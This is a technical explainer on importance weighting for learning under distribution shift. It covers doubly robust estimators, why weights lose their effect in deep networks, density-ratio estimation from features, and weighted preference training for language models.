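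| Noise level | Examples | Unweighted | True weights | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 2.08 |
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 500 | 2.00 | 2.44 | 3.69 |
| 1.0 | 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

The unweighted network had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of noise and sample size. With a flexible enough model, the true weights remove little bias and reduce the effective sample size to about a sixth of the actual size. The estimated weights were also inaccurate. In a separate test with 500 inputs from each distribution, their mean squared error was 3.98, hardly better than the 5 from giving every input a weight of 1.

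This is good evidence that weighting can hurt even when the weights are exact, but the regression simulations all used the same moderate shift and the same pair of functions. Xu and colleagues caution that unweighted training is not always nearly optimal, and cite the constrained kernel regression of Ma and colleagues as a counterexample.

### Combining weights with a model of the labels

An analyst who doesn't fully trust either the weights or the label model can combine them so that each corrects the other. Suppose 5% of young people and 25% of old people have a disease. With the age shares used earlier, the true rate in the target is 15%. The analyst estimates the old people's weight as 4 instead of 5, and the label model predicts a 20% risk for them instead of 25%. The weight and predicted risk for young people are correct.

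- Weighting the training labels gives 2.5% + 0.1 × 4 × 25% = 12.5%.
- Averaging the label model over the target gives 2.5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%.
- Starting from the second estimate and adding the weighted average of the model's training errors gives 12.5% + 0.1 × 4 × (25% − 20%) = 14.5%.

Each simple estimate is 2.5 percentage points too low, but the combined estimate is only 0.5 points too low. The two mistakes multiply, so the combined error is a fifth of a fifth of the 12.5 points that old people contribute. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because the error would vanish if either the weight or the label model were exact.

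Kato and colleagues applied the idea to training under covariate shift in 2023. With estimated weights ŵ and a preliminary label model f₀, their method chooses the model g that minimises

(1/n_train) Σ ŵ(x_i) · [ (y_i − g(x_i))² − (f₀(x_i) − g(x_i))² ] + (1/n_target) Σ (f₀(x_j) − g(x_j))².

The last sum uses the predictions of f₀ in place of the missing target labels. The first sum uses the real training labels to correct for the errors of f₀.

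Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, derive the first bounds for finite samples. If all labels and models in the class lie between −1 and 1, the squared error on the target is at most

4 · (root mean square error of ŵ) · (root mean square error of f₀)

plus terms that depend on the sample sizes and the complexity of the class. Both errors are averages over the training distribution. For suitably restricted neural networks, the extra terms shrink like one over the square root of the smaller sample. If each error is 0.1, the product term is 0.04. If the weights have an error of 1, as is easily possible for a large shift, the term is 0.4 and the label model does most of the work.

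The theorem assumes that the class contains f and that the estimated weights are bounded, so the weights can be consistent only if the true ratio is bounded too. Under those conditions, standard learning theory shows that an unweighted fit has excess error of order 1/√n on the training distribution, and hence of order B/√n on the target. The doubly robust bound therefore has no better rate than the bound for unweighted training, although its constants may be better. The method seems more useful when g has to be simple and f₀ does not, as with the line and the curve. The theorem does not cover that case, but the product form of the bias does not depend on g being correct.

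For parametric models, Lee and Ma state a faster rate of 1/n that holds however inaccurate the estimated weights ŵ and the predictor f₀ are. This cannot be true in general. Suppose the training and target distributions are the same, the average label is 0.5 everywhere, and the analyst fits a constant. If every estimated weight is 0.5 instead of 1 and f₀ predicts 0, the fitted constant converges to 0.25 instead of 0.5. The method works only if at least one of the two estimates is accurate.

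## Neural classifiers and language models trained with weights

In the simulations by Xu, Yu and Huang, a neural network did worse with the exact weights than with none. Exact weights can also lose nearly all their influence on a network's predictions if the network can fit every training example and trains for long enough.

### How the effect fades

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each. They gave either class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network called dogs. By the end, that share had no clear relation to the weights.

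The final networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. These figures are not quite comparable because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some random variation.

These weights depend on the class, so the experiment concerns target shift, not covariate shift. When labels are clean, the lack of a lasting effect is to be expected, since a photograph of a cat shows a cat however common cats are. In a more informative second experiment, Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the images in each class the wrong label. If images labelled "dog" then get more than 19 times the weight of images labelled "cat", the cat pictures labelled "dog" outweigh the correctly labelled cat pictures, so the classifier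 with the lowest expected weighted error would call every image a dog. The network instead fitted all the labels, right and wrong, and the weights again made little difference.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually train BERT on such a task for only three or four epochs, and the weights still matter at that point. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), also found an early effect that later disappeared.

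### Why the weights stop mattering

Two training examples are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose one input is at −1 with label 0 and the other is at 1 with label 1. A classifier computes the score ax + b and predicts label 1 if the score is positive, so its boundary is at −b/a. With an exponential loss and weights w₀ and w₁, the total loss is

w₁ · exp(−(a + b)) + w₀ · exp(−(a − b)).

For any slope a, the best intercept is b = ½ log(w₁/w₀). If the second example weighs 256 times as much as the first, b is 2.77. At a slope of 3, the boundary is at −0.92, close to the lighter example. But once both examples are on the correct side, increasing a always reduces the loss further. The boundary moves to −0.28 at a slope of 10 and −0.09 at a slope of 30, and it approaches the midpoint, 0, whatever the weights are.

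The approach is slow because the slope grows only logarithmically with the number of training steps. Reaching a slope of 10 takes more than a thousand times as many steps as reaching a slope of 3.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the general result for linear classifiers on separable data, which some linear classifier fits without error. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example. The weights change how quickly it converges but not which boundary it reaches. The bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the bound can require going from a thousand steps to a million.

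The proof requires every weight to lie between 1/M and M for some constant M, so it doesn't cover weights of zero, which remove examples and can move the boundary. Consistent with this, Byrd and Lipton also found that removing images of one class from the training set changed the network's predictions, but giving the remaining images of that class more weight did not reverse the change.

If the data are not separable, the weights do affect the final classifier, because it must make some errors and the weights determine which errors add most to the loss. The straight line fitted to a curve was an example. A network that fits every training example has no training errors to trade off, so its predictions on new inputs depend on where the training examples lie and how the network interpolates between them.

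### Preserving the effect

Stopping training early is one way to preserve the effect of the weights. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it had made similar progress on all four by step 70. These figures are for the training images. For a simplified model of the network, they prove that weights equalise the learning speeds but don't change the end point of training.

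Another option is an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the network's parameters to the loss. In the example with two points, a penalty on the slope stops it from growing. The boundary stays at −0.92 if the slope stops at 3, and at −0.28 if it stops at 10. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of weighting in their networks, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They objected that the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the density ratio. Early stopping has the same problem, since the density ratio doesn't determine when to stop.

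Changing the loss can also give the weights a permanent effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) studies losses that fall as an inverse power of the score instead of exponentially. If the loss in the two-point example falls like one over the squared score, gradient descent moves the boundary towards −0.6 instead of 0. But −0.6 is not necessarily the right place for it. There are no training examples between −1 and 1, and how common each input is in the target doesn't determine where the labels change.

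A fourth approach is to keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, often on data that this layer can't separate. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weighting still works then, but that the density ratio may be the wrong weight. Their theory assumes two normally distributed classes and a squared loss, and it aims to minimise the error on the worse class. Let π be the rare class's share of the data and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. Relative to the common class, the rare class should have weight

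(1 − π)/π + ( (1 − π)/π − 1 ) · δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the density ratio for a target with classes of equal size. If the rare class makes up 20% of 2,500 examples and there are 500 features, that term is 4 but the best weight is 7. The correction disappears as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 features or more, no finite weight makes the two classes' errors equal. Byrd and Lipton had suggested discarding examples of the common class instead of weighting, but weighting did better in this setting because it uses all the data.

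### Estimating the ratio from features

So far the weights have been given. For images and text, estimating them means facing the problem of the billion cells again. A common solution is to reduce each input x to a few features z = φ(x) and estimate the ratio for those:

w_φ(z) = p_target(z)/p_train(z) = E_train[ w(x) | φ(x) = z ].

The feature ratio is the average of the true weights over all training inputs with the same features. Averaging cannot increase the weights' second moment. Two different images can also have similar features, so the estimate no longer depends on the same image appearing in both samples.

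Hashing is one simple way to turn text into features. A fixed rule assigns every word to one of, say, 10,000 buckets, and the features are the number of words in each bucket. If an analyst treats words as independent draws, there are only 10,000 ratios to estimate, and each word multiplies the text's weight by the ratio for its bucket. Five words from buckets that are three times as common in the target data as in the training data multiply the weight by 243. However, the counts don't record word order, so the reviews "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" get the same weight, although only the first is favourable.

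Whether such a loss matters depends on the average being estimated. With exact feature weights, reweighting gives

Σ p_target(z) · E_train[ L(x) | z ],

while the true target loss has E_target in place of E_train. The two agree if inputs with the same features have the same average loss in both distributions. Covariate shift for the full inputs does not guarantee this. In the example with two age groups, suppose that the features record symptoms but not age, and that symptoms are equally common in both groups. The feature ratio is then 1 everywhere, and the estimated target error is 7% instead of 15%.

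Useful features for estimating the weights often come from a trained network, but here training the network requires the weights. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) avoids this circularity by alternating between the two steps. For each small batch of examples, the method estimates weights from the current network's features, then uses them to update the network. Because it allows both inputs and labels to shift, the weights depend on both, and estimating them requires a small set of labelled target examples. In one test with noisy CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy was 44% with ordinary importance weighting and up to 80% with the alternating method.

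The features can be the outputs of a hidden layer or the current loss on each example. The argument for using hidden-layer outputs assumes that the map φ from inputs to features is invertible, so that the features keep all the information in the input. A continuous map from many dimensions to far fewer cannot be invertible in general, but φ could be invertible on the real inputs if they lie on a low-dimensional surface.

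The loss is a single number, so it discards much more information. Exact loss-based weights still give the current network's target loss correctly, because the loss is itself the feature used for weighting. But they may not give the right direction for improving the network. For example, a mislabelled image of a cat and a correctly labelled image of an unusual dog can have the same loss and so get the same weight, although only the dog image is useful for learning the target.

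Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, acknowledge that weights based on features only approximate the true ones, and give this as a reason not to compute them too precisely. Their newer method takes one or a few small steps towards better weights in each batch and reaches similar or better accuracy in much less time.

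Some methods called reweighting do not estimate a density ratio. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that first trains a simple model and then gives more weight to the examples that model got wrong. This may help with difficult examples, but the weighted loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the loss on any particular target.

### Preference training for language models

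Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, bring the alternating method to language models. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses. Each example has a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a label b, which is 1 if people preferred the first response and −1 if they preferred the second. DPO gives each response a reward,

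r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) ),

where π is the probability that the model gives the response, π_ref is its probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. The loss is

−log σ( b · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

If the model is identical to the reference, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving the probability of the other lowers the loss to 0.626.

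The weighted version multiplies each example's loss by the target-to-training density ratio for the whole example (prompt, responses and label). Because the ratio includes the label, the method allows people in the target to have different preferences about the same responses, so it does not assume covariate shift. It needs overlap and a small set of labelled target examples. It estimates the ratio from either the loss or the two rewards, so it works with one or two numbers instead of a long text.

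Training usually starts with the model equal to the reference, so at first every reward is 0, every loss is 0.693, and every example gets the same estimated weight. These values contain no information about the shift. The weights can distinguish useful examples from the others only after training has changed the model, and only if it has changed the rewards for the two kinds differently.

Lodkaew and colleagues tested three shifts. In each, the training data combined examples of the target type with examples of another type:

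| Target | Other examples in training | Data set |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless responses | Helpful but harmful responses | SafeRLHF |
| Preference labels from Indian culture | Preference labels from American culture | CALI |
| Science | Science fiction | SHP |

Lodkaew and colleagues report a win rate (the share of comparisons in which a model's response is preferred) about 4% higher overall than with ordinary DPO. The improvement was smaller for the cultural shift than for the other two. Performance fell as the shift became more severe. The choice of ratio estimator made no significant difference, but the weights differed more clearly when the method estimated them from rewards than when it used losses.

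The weights can be estimated here because the training data mix target-type examples with another type. If target-type examples make up a fifth of the data, no true weight can exceed 5, by the same argument as for a clinic that treats part of a region's patients. If the two types are also completely distinct, the correct weights are 5 for the target type and 0 for the other. Recognising the relevant fifth of the data is then enough, and this is much easier than estimating an arbitrary ratio between texts. The experiments indirectly test whether losses and rewards are informative enough to improve training. They don't test the overlap assumption, because their training data are built to satisfy it, so they don't show what would happen if the data contained no harmless responses or no Indian preference labels.

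Sometimes the ratio can be calculated exactly, without estimation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) weights preference training to account for the difference between the model and its reference, and both models assign a known probability to every response. The method caps the ratio because the weights can still vary enormously. If the model makes each of 100 successive words 10% more probable than the reference does, the ratio for the whole response is almost 14,000.

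### Target inputs that are absent from training

Without overlap, the weighted training loss leaves out part of the target. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, fill this gap with labelled target examples. Let α be the share of the target that could occur in training. The target loss is then

α · (average loss on that part) + (1 − α) · (average loss on the rest).

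Weighted training data can estimate the first average, but only target examples can estimate the second. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly on the training data to obtain features.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that the training features occupy.
3. Use it to divide the labelled target examples into those inside and outside the region. The share inside is the estimate of α.
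4. Train on the weighted training data together with the target examples from outside the region.

Their illustration uses four squares in a two-by-two grid. The training data cover only the two squares on the left, and the upper square has a different label from the lower one. The target covers all four squares equally. Ordinary weighting works well if the labels on the right match those on the left, but it gets only half the target right if they are reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so this is the same ambiguity as with the alternating points.

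The new method succeeds in both versions with 200 training examples and one labelled target example per square. Since α is 1/2, the two target examples on the right together have as much weight as all 200 training examples, so each has 100 times the weight of a training example. One label per square is enough only because every point in a square has the same label. If labels varied within the squares or were noisy, the method would need many more target examples.

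Fang and colleagues also tested the method on images. In one task, a network learned to tell odd from even digits. The training data contained only the digits 0 to 3, but the target contained all ten, and the researchers had two labelled target images of each digit. In another task, the training digits were all red and the target digits were red, green or blue. In a third, the training data contained only two of the five kinds of object in each category. The new method was generally more accurate than ordinary weighting and other methods for adapting to a new distribution, including when the training labels were also noisy.

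The division in step 3 can be wrong, because a finite sample is not enough to tell whether a region never occurs in training or occurs very rarely. In the experiments, treating an outside example as inside did more harm than the reverse, because it makes the method more like ordinary weighting. Treating a very rare region as outside may even help, since labelled target examples then replace a few training examples that would have had enormous weights.

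### Guarantees from labelled target data

The experiments with images and language models measure average performance on shifts that the researchers chose. They can show that one method did better than another on those shifts, but they can't guarantee that the better method will be accurate on a different target. For example, a network trained on two labelled images of each digit from 4 to 9 learns nothing about how to label a symbol absent from both data sets.

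For a single known target, labelled examples can bound a classifier's error without any weights, if the analyst keeps them out of training and uses them only to measure the finished classifier's error. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most 27 percentage points for 20 examples and 4 for 1,000. This requires neither overlap nor covariate shift, but the examples must be a random sample from the target. Fang and colleagues list the same requirement as a limitation of their method, and warn that using the same target examples for training and validation may make the results look too good.
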